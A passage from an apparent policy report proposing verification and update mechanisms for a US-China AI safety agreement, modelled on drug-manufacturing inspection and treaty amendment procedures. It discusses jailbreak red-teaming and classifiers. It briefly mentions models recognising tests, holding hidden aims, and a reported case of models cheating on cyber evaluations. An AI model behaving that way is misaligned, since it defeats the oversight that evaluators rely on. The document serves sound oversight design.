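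China's drug regulator joined ICH in 2017, so China and the United States now share many guidelines. They have no comparable agreement on inspections, and the FDA still sends its own staff to Chinese factories. American and Chinese negotiators might similarly agree on a common text for AI fairly quickly but refuse for decades to rely on each other's inspectors. A first agreement should therefore assume joint or foreign inspection.

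### Each maker's own process, with some parts fixed

Each company files a description of its own manufacturing process with the regulator, because no international guideline could prescribe how to make every medicine. ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12* (2019) sets out how to decide which parts of that description should bind the company. The binding parts, called "established conditions", are the information "considered necessary to assure product quality". The rest is supportive information, which the company can change without telling the regulator.

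The company proposes and justifies a list of established conditions, which the regulator approves. Each condition gets a category based on risk. The company must wait for approval before making a high-risk change. For a moderate- or low-risk change, it only has to notify the regulator, in some cases afterwards. It records all other changes internally, where inspectors can find them.

ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12 Annexes* (2019) includes a worked example about a machine that mixes powder for tablets. The powder must be evenly mixed, or some tablets will contain too much of the drug and others too little. How much of the process the regulator fixes depends on what the company knows about it.

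| | Company has studied the process little | Company has studied it thoroughly | Company measures the mix as it forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing speed | 20 turns a minute | 10 to 20 turns a minute | Not fixed; usually 15 |
| Mixing time | 20 minutes | 15 to 25 minutes | Not fixed; usually 20 |
| Test of evenness | Laboratory test | None at this step | Sensor on the machine |
| To go outside the fixed speed or time | Notify the regulator | Notify the regulator | No fixed limits, so no report |
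| To replace the test method | Notify the regulator | Not applicable | Wait for approval |

The first column is a procedural requirement, and the last is close to an outcome requirement. A company can move from the first to the last by showing that it understands its process and can measure the result. Once the regulator relies on the sensor, it regulates the sensor more strictly than it regulated the mixing speed.

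An AI agreement could work the same way. If a developer could reliably measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests, the agreement could fix that test and let the developer vary the training. Nobody has a comparable test for hidden aims. For that risk, every developer belongs in the first column, with narrow limits on many steps, because neither the developer nor the verifier knows which steps matter.

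Q12 also lets a company agree on a change with the regulator before making it. The company submits a protocol that describes the change, the tests it will run and the criteria the results must meet. If the regulator approves the protocol and the results later meet the criteria, the company can usually make the change with a shorter review or only a notification. If the results fall short, it must follow the ordinary procedure.

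AI developers could use such protocols often. Suppose a developer expects to retrain its biology classifier every two months. The protocol might require each new version to block at least as many of 500 dangerous requests as the last one, and no more of 500 harmless ones. The developer could then install each version that passed and notify the verifier the same day, but would need prior approval to remove the classifier. Such a protocol would be more practical than cancelling a certificate whenever a fingerprint changes, as long as the new fingerprint was recorded.

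The regulator's assessors judge whether the filed process is good enough, while its inspectors visit the factory and check whether staff follow it. Under Q12, the two groups should share information, so that inspectors arrive with the current list of established conditions and assessors learn what the inspectors found. An AI agreement with approved plans would need the same exchange.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that most comments to FDA on the 2018 draft guideline were about a conflict between established conditions and the law in some ICH regions. EMA received the same objection. The final guideline defers to regional law and generally doesn't require companies to identify established conditions. Before signing an AI agreement, governments would need to check that a company's filed conditions would be enforceable under their own law.

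### False records and missed dangers

The best-known case of falsified records involved Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the settlement cost $500 million. Among other things, the company had given FDA false dates for stability tests, which show whether a drug deteriorates in storage. Staff had run some tests weeks or months after the reported dates, and had run tests close together that should have been months apart. A former executive had reported the company and received more than $48 million as a whistleblower. Daily fingerprints like those described earlier would have made the dates much harder to falsify.

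In 2007 and 2008, neither inspections nor laboratory tests stopped contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, from reaching patients. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had replaced part of the heparin with a cheaper chemical so similar that the standard tests could not tell them apart. American officials linked the contaminated drug to as many as 81 deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another with a similar name. An AI agreement would face both problems: an incomplete list of sites and a fixed test that a cheat can learn to pass.

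Even when a company is honest, controls on process changes give little protection against a hazard that nobody thinks to test for. In 2012 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. The new process also produced NDMA, a probable cause of cancer, which the routine tests were not designed to find. Regulators learned of the contamination only in 2018. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people had taken the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer.

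Inspectors can also miss a pattern if they read one record at a time. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a drug company that used an AI tool to grade production faults by severity. Each grade looked reasonable, and staff approved them all. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the tool had never graded a fault at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and its reports lacked the words the tool relied on. Inspectors of red-teaming records should likewise compare results across teams and subjects, since a team that never finds a serious jailbreak may need investigating.

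### Annex 22 and the speed of new rules

That company's problem falls under Annex 22, a proposed European rule on the use of AI in drug factories. The rule's history shows how fast an experienced regulatory system can write rules for AI, though this one would not apply to AI developers' safety training.

The European Commission and PIC/S put the draft out for consultation from July to October 2025. It is six pages long, according to Drapeau. For decisions that directly affect patients, product quality or data, the draft would allow only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For permitted models, the company would have to set the pass mark before testing and keep the test data away from anyone training the model. The model would also have to perform at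 least as well as the process it replaces, which is hard to show if the company never measured how often its staff made mistakes.

The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, or more than 200 for each page. EMA (2026) reports that in February 2026 industry groups asked regulators for templates, checklists and worked examples on AI, and for more flexibility to use generative AI in critical work. Regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context. IFPMA, the international association of drug companies, complains in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* that the draft is worded "very prescriptively and restrictively" and notes that it could spread to other countries through PIC/S. IFPMA's members would save money if they could use generative AI more widely, but the worry about spread is reasonable because harmonisation spreads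 mistakes between countries as easily as good rules.

EMA then began to reconsider the ban. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable. EMA asked the experts whether they could reliably catch invented data, and whether some decisions are too critical for any safeguard to be enough. In February, EMA had expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. By June it had moved the date to early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026), and in November the annex was still a draft.

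Even if EMA keeps to that date, the six-page text will have taken about a year and a half to go from first draft to publication. Anthropic released several models in that time, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some of the delay was useful, because regulators learned from the consultation that many users considered the central restriction too broad. But a treaty annex that needed agreement from both the United States and China could easily take longer.

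Drapeau, a critic who works in the industry, argues that several of the draft's controls would fail for language models even if EMA lifted the ban. A drug company cannot show that its test questions were absent from training data it has never seen. It also cannot freeze a model that an outside supplier may update at any time. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have an advantage because they would deal directly with the developer, which has the training data and controls the weights.

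While Europe was revising its draft, the FDA applied its existing rules to AI. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the agency sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and master production records, and had put them into use without adequate review. The FDA cited the regulation that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications. That requirement applies no matter who or what wrote the document, so it didn't need to be amended for AI. The European draft depends on technical properties of the software, and debate over those properties has delayed it. An AI agreement should put duties such as approval and record-keeping in its most permanent text, and technical descriptions of models in the parts that are easiest to change.

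### How far the comparison holds

A well-equipped laboratory anywhere can buy a box of tablets and measure how much of the drug each one contains, without the manufacturer's permission. An AI model might recognise that it is being tested, which a tablet can't do. The model's score also depends on prompts, settings and graders, and no present test can establish its aims. Chemical tests can miss things too, as they did in the heparin case, but once chemists suspected a contaminant, they identified it within weeks and gave other laboratories a test for it. Researchers who suspect that a model has a hidden aim may never be able to find out whether it does.

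A drug company may also make the same tablet thousands of times, so last year's validation is good evidence about this year's batches. An AI developer, by contrast, trains a frontier model once and has usually changed its methods by the time it trains the next. The closest equivalent to a batch is an update to an existing model, for which the developer may reuse much of the same safety data and many of the same tests. Validation would make more sense for those updates than for a new model.

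Medicine also has decades of outcome data. FDA could estimate one extra cancer case in 8,000 people because scientists had long studied NDMA and related chemicals. No such record exists for catastrophic AI failures. Loose GMP wording such as "adequate" is also safer in medicine, because inspectors share long training and harm to patients eventually reveals bad judgments. An AI agreement that copied this wording would have neither safeguard.

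Commercial incentives also differ between the two industries. Drug companies accept foreign inspection because they want to sell in foreign markets, and mutual recognition saves them from hosting several teams of inspectors. Chinese and American AI developers have less to gain commercially, since governments already restrict trade between the two countries in advanced AI. Their governments would have to value inspection for the reassurance it provides.

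Many GMP rules could apply to AI because they never depended on chemistry or outcome data. One worker weighs an ingredient and a second checks the scale, for example, because people make mistakes and sometimes lie. The same precaution would work for safety fine-tuning. One engineer could select the data files and a second could confirm their fingerprints before training starts, with both names in the record. The rules could also require a quality unit outside the product team to sign before release, so that responsibility for the decision is clear.

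Reserve samples may work even better for AI than for medicines, because a stored tablet eventually deteriorates and a copy of a model's weights doesn't. If researchers invented a reliable test for hidden aims in 2029, inspectors could run it on every model that developers had kept since the agreement began. The five years suggested earlier for keeping weights might therefore be too short. Developers could hold each copy in a sealed store on their own premises and lodge only its fingerprint abroad, so a rival government would never have the weights.

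The two governments could also try the inspection method before they agree on the rules. An American and a Chinese inspector could visit the same willing developer, perhaps a small company in a third country, and write separate reports on whether it had followed its own filed procedures. Comparing the reports would show where the inspectors read the same records differently. The FDA and its European counterparts had worked from similar rules for years before they observed each other's inspections. This trial would let AI inspectors start much earlier.

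## Keeping agreed procedures up to date

Any inspectorate that takes years to build will start work with procedures written for older models. Negotiators therefore need to know how quickly those procedures go out of date, and to agree on a way to update them without a new treaty each time.

### How fast a specification ages

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The experts who chaired the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice suggested reviewing it on a regular cycle, such as every two years. Over 24 months, growth at METR's rate would be

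2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100.

If models could complete one-hour tasks at one review, they could complete hundred-hour tasks by the next. METR earlier estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The table compares the two rates.

| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
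|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | About 100 times | 11 times |

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time were off by 10%, growth over two years would still be between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

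However, a task that takes a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Skill at software is also only a rough guide to how soon a rule about biological weapons will go out of date. But even the slower rate gives an elevenfold increase between reviews, so a two-year cycle is too slow for any number that depends on what models can do.

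### When developers replace the method

A specification can go out of date when developers replace the method it prescribes, its test becomes too easy or too well known, or its threshold covers the wrong models. Changes in safety training since 2022 illustrate the first problem.

| Date | New method | Rule that would have become outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | OpenAI trains InstructGPT on people's rankings of its answers | One that counts only demonstrations |
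| December 2022 | Anthropic's "constitutional AI" has a model judge answers against written principles | A minimum number of human judgments about harmful answers |
| May 2023 | Stanford researchers publish direct preference optimisation | A requirement to train a separate grading model |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches models to reason about safety rules before answering | One that covers only the final answer |
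| August 2025 | OpenAI trains models to give safe completions | A minimum number of refusals |
| 2026 | AI agents invent and test more than a thousand training methods in an Anthropic experiment | A closed list of approved methods |

Developers still use demonstrations and human rankings alongside newer methods, so an outdated rule would probably have wasted effort without making models less safe. A rule requiring developers to keep the training data and save the weights before and after safety training would have worked for all six methods. Record-keeping rules can therefore stay in force much longer than rules that name a technique.

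### When a test becomes too easy

Tests can go out of date within a year. The tasks in METR's original time-horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the test as nearly saturated in March, a year after METR introduced the measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If an agreement had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether the model needed them.

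Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had also become too easy for Opus 4.6. FAR.AI's jailbreak test clearly separated Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test couldn't show which of these four was best defended, or whether the newer models were harder to break than the older ones.

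*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks, mostly of general ability. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the best anyone has achieved and too similar to tell apart statistically. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. The four benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than the 56 public ones, but four is too few to prove much.

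An agreement could retire a test automatically once it was saturated, but only if it fixed the formula in advance. Akhtar and colleagues use an index,

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose that the top five models score between 96% and 98% on a refusal test with 1,000 questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, the paper's default formula treats 1,000 questions as if there were only about 32, and the index is 0.80. If the formula counted all 1,000, the index would be 0.001. The same scores would therefore retire the test under one version of the formula and keep it under the other.

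Similar scores are not always a problem, since they may show that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. If every model reliably refuses every dangerous request, a refusal test can stay in the agreement to catch a new developer whose model does not. A dangerous-capability test is less useful once every new model scores near the top, because inspectors can't use it to clear any of them or to tell how far a model's abilities go beyond the test.

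Replacing such a test is expensive because experts have to try the new tasks first. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take specialists more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current rate, they would reach 32 hours within a month. They would take about a year to reach 256 hours, but the same number of attempts at tasks of that length would take specialists 25,600 hours.

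### When a threshold catches the wrong models

A threshold based on training computation can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to exceed it, which is one reason to expect the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations to cover far more models than intended. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. If such improvements cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A rule that started at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

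The chairs of the European Commission's drafting group suggest updating the threshold, considering capabilities as well as computation, and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption that their model is risky. Only raising the threshold would exclude some harmless models but also more of the small, capable ones. An agreement should therefore have a second trigger based on capability tests, even though those tests will need to be replaced regularly.

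### How three treaties change their technical rules

The Montreal Protocol phases out gases that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed gas by "adjustment", without ratification, but adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

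Adjustments have taken about eight months to enter into force after adoption. The parties adopted the first set on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) lists a later set as adopted on 7 December 1995 and in force from 5 August 1996. Including the notice given before the meeting, the whole process takes at least 14 months. The parties used this process seven times between 1990 and 2018. The 1987 text aimed to halve developed countries' use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the late 1990s, but the adjusted text required them to stop almost completely from 1996.

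The original voting rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the gases. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. An AI agreement with many members would face the same choice. Votes weighted by computing power would leave the United States and China in control, while one vote per country would let states with no frontier developers write the rules for states that have them. Requiring a majority in each group would avoid both outcomes.

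The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, made its main safety treaty, SOLAS, easier to amend by counting governments that do nothing as accepting a change. The 1960 version required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. The 1974 version introduced the new procedure, called tacit acceptance, for most of its technical annexes. An amendment counts as accepted after two years, or a different period of at least one year, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months after that. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, but at METR's rate AI time horizons would grow 32- to 100-fold in that time.

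Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists start with a recommendation from its Executive Council. If no state objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If a state objects, *CWC Treaty Article 15* sends the proposal to the full Conference of member states. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after official notice.

States first changed the lists after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents, and Russia made a separate proposal. On 9 April 2019, Russia objected to one of these proposals and Burundi to the other, so both went to the Conference (CBW Events, 2019). Russia dropped its opposition after other states accepted its proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The Conference approved both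 proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack (OPCW, 2020). The Convention's general-purpose criterion already covered Novichok agents, which limited the harm from the delay.

### Faster ways to update

China's 2024 technical guidance, on which the current national standard builds, told companies to renew their banks of test questions at least monthly. This is much more frequent than updates under any of the treaties, because each provider can write its own questions without a vote. In CSET's translation, the current standard gives continuous updating of a question bank as an example of a training measure. It also suggests using the bank to improve the model, so an inspector would have to use different questions.

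The Chinese standard also has a citation rule that could be useful in a treaty. When it cites another document with a date, only that edition applies, and when it gives no date, the latest edition applies. An AI agreement could cite a test suite without a date, so that each new edition became binding on publication. But the suite's publisher could then change what the agreement requires, so governments should cite a suite this way only if they jointly control its publisher.

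The chairs of the European Code say that its regular reviews need not be as thorough as the original nine months of drafting. They would also allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". The AI Office would issue guidance between reviews. These proposals suit a regulator that can act alone, but an agreement between rivals would also have to specify who may declare an emergency.

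Some organisations publish numbered versions of a standard or test. FAR.AI calls its safeguard standard Version 1.0 and plans to revise it periodically. Version 1.0 excludes attacks that adapt to a model's replies, leaving them for a later version. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. A certificate that names the version makes clear which rules a model met. Models tested under different versions are harder to compare, so whenever the version changes, laboratories should run the old and new versions on the same few models.

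Expiry dates force the parties to decide whether to renew something, but they are safer on certificates than on pass marks. If a pass mark lapsed after a year unless the parties renewed it, a government that disliked the mark could abolish it by refusing to vote. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as a company's safety culture, and extra reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. A model's certificate could likewise last for six months, or until a serious incident if one came sooner.

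A reference to the "state of the art" needs no formal updating, but the parties may disagree about what it means at a given time. Timm and colleagues apply the phrase to defences that are publicly described and that several developers already use in their products. An agreement could be more exact and count a technique as state of the art six months after two unrelated developers have published and deployed it. Inspectors could check the publication and deployment dates. However, developers might publish less to avoid creating new obligations, so the rule would work best for techniques that governments had agreed to share.

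| Mechanism | Who decides | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds including a majority of each group | About 8 months, after at least 6 months' notice |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Parties accept unless enough of them object | Usually 18–24 months |
| Chemical weapons lists | Executive Council if nobody objects; otherwise the Conference | 27 months from attack to new rule in the Novichok case |
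| Chinese question banks | Each provider | A month or less |
| European Code, as proposed | European Commission | About every two years; emergencies immediately |
| Numbered versions | The publisher | Whenever the publisher chooses |
| Expiry dates | Nobody, unless the parties renew | On the stated date |
| "State of the art" | Whoever interprets the text | Immediately, but open to dispute |

### Objections to easier updating

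Some governments will object to a technical body that can bind them without asking for their consent again. In the Novichok case, OPCW (2019) confirmed that no state had to ratify or accept the new lists. *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze) describes how IMO amendments become binding unless states explicitly reject them. But states agree to these procedures when they join the treaties, and both the United States and China belong to all three. They might still be warier about AI than about ships' equipment. The treaty could reassure them by limiting what the body may change. For example, the body might be allowed to raise the red-teaming minimum by up to half in one year, but not to add inspection rights.

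A veto is harder to avoid with only two main parties, because either can block any change that needs both, and the voting rules of the larger treaties would not help. The treaty could instead schedule changes in advance, for instance by raising the red-teaming minimum by 10% every six months unless both governments agreed on another figure. Refusing to negotiate would then not preserve the old rule, because the scheduled increase would still take effect. If the increases became excessive, both governments would have a reason to agree on something better. Governments can also trade proposals, as they did over Novichok.

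Companies will press for weaker rules, especially if a competitor outside the agreement is catching up. Weakening a numerical requirement should therefore require both governments' explicit agreement, while strengthening it within the treaty's limits could happen by tacit acceptance. It may be harder to tell whether a new test is weaker than the old one, so laboratories could run both on several reference models, including some known to be unsafe. If an unsafe model failed the old test but passed the new one, the change would need explicit agreement. The Montreal Protocol also lets any party adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires, and an AI agreement should do the same.

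Developers can reasonably complain that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing, so the agreement could change numerical requirements only once a year, on a fixed date and with six months' notice. New test questions would need no notice, because an honest developer does not prepare for particular questions. The drawback of six months' notice is that time horizons may triple before a new requirement takes effect.

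Emergency rules would cover some of that gap. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, so an emergency procedure has to work within days. The procedure could let either government immediately require a specific retest of every similar model if it showed the other government the evidence. The requirement would lapse after 90 days unless both governments confirmed it. A government would have less reason to use the procedure just to delay a rival, because the retest would apply equally to its own companies.

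Finally, a rule may change while a developer is training a model. Some other treaties exempt work already under way. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* describes a requirement for large container ships and bulk carriers to carry an electronic device that measures how far the ship is leaning, which applies only to ships built on or after 1 January 2026. The Montreal Protocol let some countries count production from factories that were under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, if they finished the factories by the end of 1990.

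An AI agreement could similarly let a developer follow the old training rules if it had filed its starting fingerprints before the new rules were published. The model would still have to pass the current tests, because the danger to the public doesn't depend on when training began. Developers might file fingerprints for training runs they had no immediate plan to carry out, just to keep the old rules. A deadline would prevent this. For example, the exemption could end if the developer had not released the model within nine months.

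### Dividing the treaty from the technical annex

The treaty should contain duties that do not depend on current technology, and the rights and limits that governments would be unwilling to let a technical body change. The annex should contain the numbers and methods. The test questions should be kept out of both documents, because laboratories need to replace them every month or so and keep them secret. The treaty could establish a joint test office for this purpose, and the annex would say how the office must choose and check the questions.

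| Element | In the treaty | In the technical annex |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Duty to cover every powerful model; definition of "release" | Computation threshold and capability scores |
| Action | Duty to train for safety, red-team and evaluate | Accepted training methods and types of attack |
| Quantity | Lowest permitted minimums, and how fast they may rise | Current numbers of examples, hours and questions |
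| Conditions | Outside testers with adequate access | Testers' qualifications, tools and settings |
| Evidence | Duty to fingerprint and keep records | File formats and retention periods |
| Method of checking | Inspectors' rights of access and protection of secrets | Sample sizes, approved hardware and tolerances |
| Decision rule | Who must prove compliance, and what follows a breach | Pass marks and margins of error |

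The treaty should also set out the rules for changing the annex, including the emergency procedure and the exemption for models in training. Otherwise the technical body could extend its own powers by amending the annex.

It is harder to decide whether the list of risks belongs in the treaty or its annex. If the list followed the Montreal Protocol's rule for new gases, adding a risk would require ratification, which could take years. But if the technical body could add any subject, a government might try to add political speech. The list should therefore be in the annex, but adding a risk should require both governments' explicit agreement. The treaty should also limit the list to risks that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage.

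## A draft requirement tried on three developers

The article and annex below illustrate how the seven elements of a checkable requirement could fit together. No government has proposed them, and negotiators would have to settle the figures.

### Illustrative article

1. No developer may release a covered model until it has trained the model for safety, red-teamed it and evaluated it as the annex requires. Each Party shall enforce this in its own territory.
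2. "Release" means giving anyone outside the developer's staff the weights or the use of the model.
3. Before release, the developer shall lodge fingerprints of every record that the annex lists. It shall keep the records and the released weights for five years.
4. Inspectors from the other Party may choose records at random, read and re-run them at the neutral site, and interview staff. They may not take copies away.
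5. The developer must prove compliance. A record that it does not produce counts as missing.
6. No developer may release a model that it has good reason to think would help someone cause mass casualties, even if the model meets the annex. A Party that suspects a breach of this paragraph may demand a written explanation within 30 days, followed by talks.

### Illustrative technical annex

| Element | Safety training | Red-teaming | Evaluation |
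|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First release of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, or over 10²⁵ if it scores at least 50% on the joint capability test | Same | Same, and every later change to the weights or filters |
| Action | Fine-tune on examples that the developer labelled as safety data beforehand | People and software try to get harmful answers from the release version | Run the joint test office's suite on the release version |
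| Quantity | For each of 20 listed risks, 50 dangerous requests and 50 harmless look-alikes (2,000 in all) | 500 hours by people, at least 20 on each risk; 1,000 random attack combinations by software | 1,000 sealed dangerous requests, each asked three times; 1,000 harmless ones |
| Conditions | Exact copies count once | At least five outside testers, with no limit on messages | Laboratory first tests a reference model and comes within one point of its known score |
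| Evidence | Data files, training code, weights before and after | Transcripts, fingerprinted daily; contracts | Answers and grades from every run, including failed ones |
| Method of checking | Count the files, read 200 examples, re-run the training | Read 149 random transcripts and regenerate the model's replies | Re-run the suite; one person from each Party confirms each harmful answer |
| Non-compliant if | Any risk has under 50 examples of either kind, or the re-run misses the agreed tolerance | Hours fall short, or a universal jailbreak still works at release; each one found adds 100 hours | Over 50 dangerous requests get a harmful answer, or the model refuses over 50 harmless ones |

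In this requirement, the release version is the model with the filters that customers will face, or the weights alone if the developer publishes them. An hour is twelve five-minute blocks, each with at least one message from the tester. A jailbreak is universal if it works on three-quarters of the sealed requests about one risk. Inspectors repeat any check that fails before they report it.

### Where the numbers come from

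*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that numerical caps are common in treaties, but the caps researchers propose for AI differ enormously. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, three proposals would license or monitor training above thresholds ranging from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations. The annex's threshold of 10²⁶, the same as California's, is lenient by comparison, but it would cover few enough companies for a new inspectorate to handle. The 50% score on the capability test is not based on any finding.

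The minimum of two thousand examples is low. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that gains slowed after about 2,000 samples in all but one model, and *STAR-1* (2025) describes a complete safety set of 1,000. The harmless look-alikes guard against over-refusal, which rose with the number of safety examples in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025).

Five hundred hours of testing can expose a badly defended model, but it is too short to show that a well-defended one has no serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,736 hours of attacks on an Anthropic system, about 198,000 attempts, which found one serious weakness. At that rate, 500 hours would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding it. By contrast, AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours,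 according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Requiring 20 hours for each risk stops a developer from spending all its testing on the subject it defends best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The annex also defines an hour, because estimates from usage logs can be very imprecise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an earlier Anthropic exercise took 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Attack software has its own minimum, partly because the automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) succeeded more often on average than human red-teamers.

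The evaluation uses China's limits of 95% and 5%. A model needs to handle about 96% of the dangerous requests safely to have a 95% chance of passing. The developer must keep the answers as well as the scores because, in July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The figure of 149 transcripts comes from the earlier sampling table and assumes that 2% are false.

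### Alder follows the expected methods

Alder, an invented company, declares 3,400 safety examples and 620 hours of red-teaming. Its testers found one universal jailbreak in the 410th hour, and Alder fixed it. In the evaluation, the model gave harmful answers to 23 dangerous requests and refused 31 harmless ones.

The inspectors count at least 58 examples of each kind for every risk, then re-run the fine-tuning at the neutral site. The re-run requires the weights from before safety training, which are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Liu and Sharma's method also assumes that the verifier can see the starting weights, so their efficient checks would still need a guarded site.

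The jailbreak raised Alder's minimum to 600 hours. Alder exceeded that, and the repair still works. Two of the 149 transcripts do not match the regenerated replies at first, but both match when the inspectors repeat the check on the type of chip Alder had used that week. Alder is compliant, which is the verdict the drafters want.

### Birch relies on filtered data and classifiers

Birch removed documents about biological and chemical weapons from its pre-training data, and classifiers screen every conversation. It declares 300 safety examples, 15 for each risk. In 540 hours, its testers found no universal jailbreak. The service gave harmful answers to nine dangerous requests and refused 14 harmless ones. The inspectors confirm all of this, but Birch is non-compliant because it has too few examples.

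The drafters would not want that verdict, since Birch's results are better than Alder's. Measurements by Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could happen with real models. In a sample of attacks from their exercise, about 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, about 14% against one with it, and 0.5% against one with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The first two rates are probably underestimates, because the attackers had reworded their requests to get past classifiers. The system they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far more than the annex would allow, but the later system described by Cunningham and colleagues refused only 0.05%.

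The drafters therefore add an equivalence clause:

> For any listed risk except loss of control, a developer may replace the safety examples with another measure. It must show with 95% confidence, on 2,000 sealed requests about that risk, that its release version's rate of harmful answers is at most two percentage points above the reference model's. It must show this again if it changes the measure. If it publishes the weights, testers may fine-tune both models for 1,000 chip-hours each before the test.

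The clause excludes loss of control because of the problem of hidden aims. If two of the 20 risks concern loss of control, Birch must write the 170 examples it lacks for those two. It can use its classifiers for the other 18 if it passes the tests.

The main drawback is that testing is slow. The joint test office has to write 36,000 sealed requests and put each one to two models. If software marks 5% of the answers as harmful, people must check 3,600 answers, which takes 300 hours at five minutes each. They should also read some of the answers that the software passed, because the grader used by Timm and colleagues missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. Birch would have to repeat the tests each time it retrained its classifiers, unless the parties had approved a shorter protocol for updates. The risk to secrecy is smaller, because the inspectors judge the result and never open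 Birch's pre-training data.

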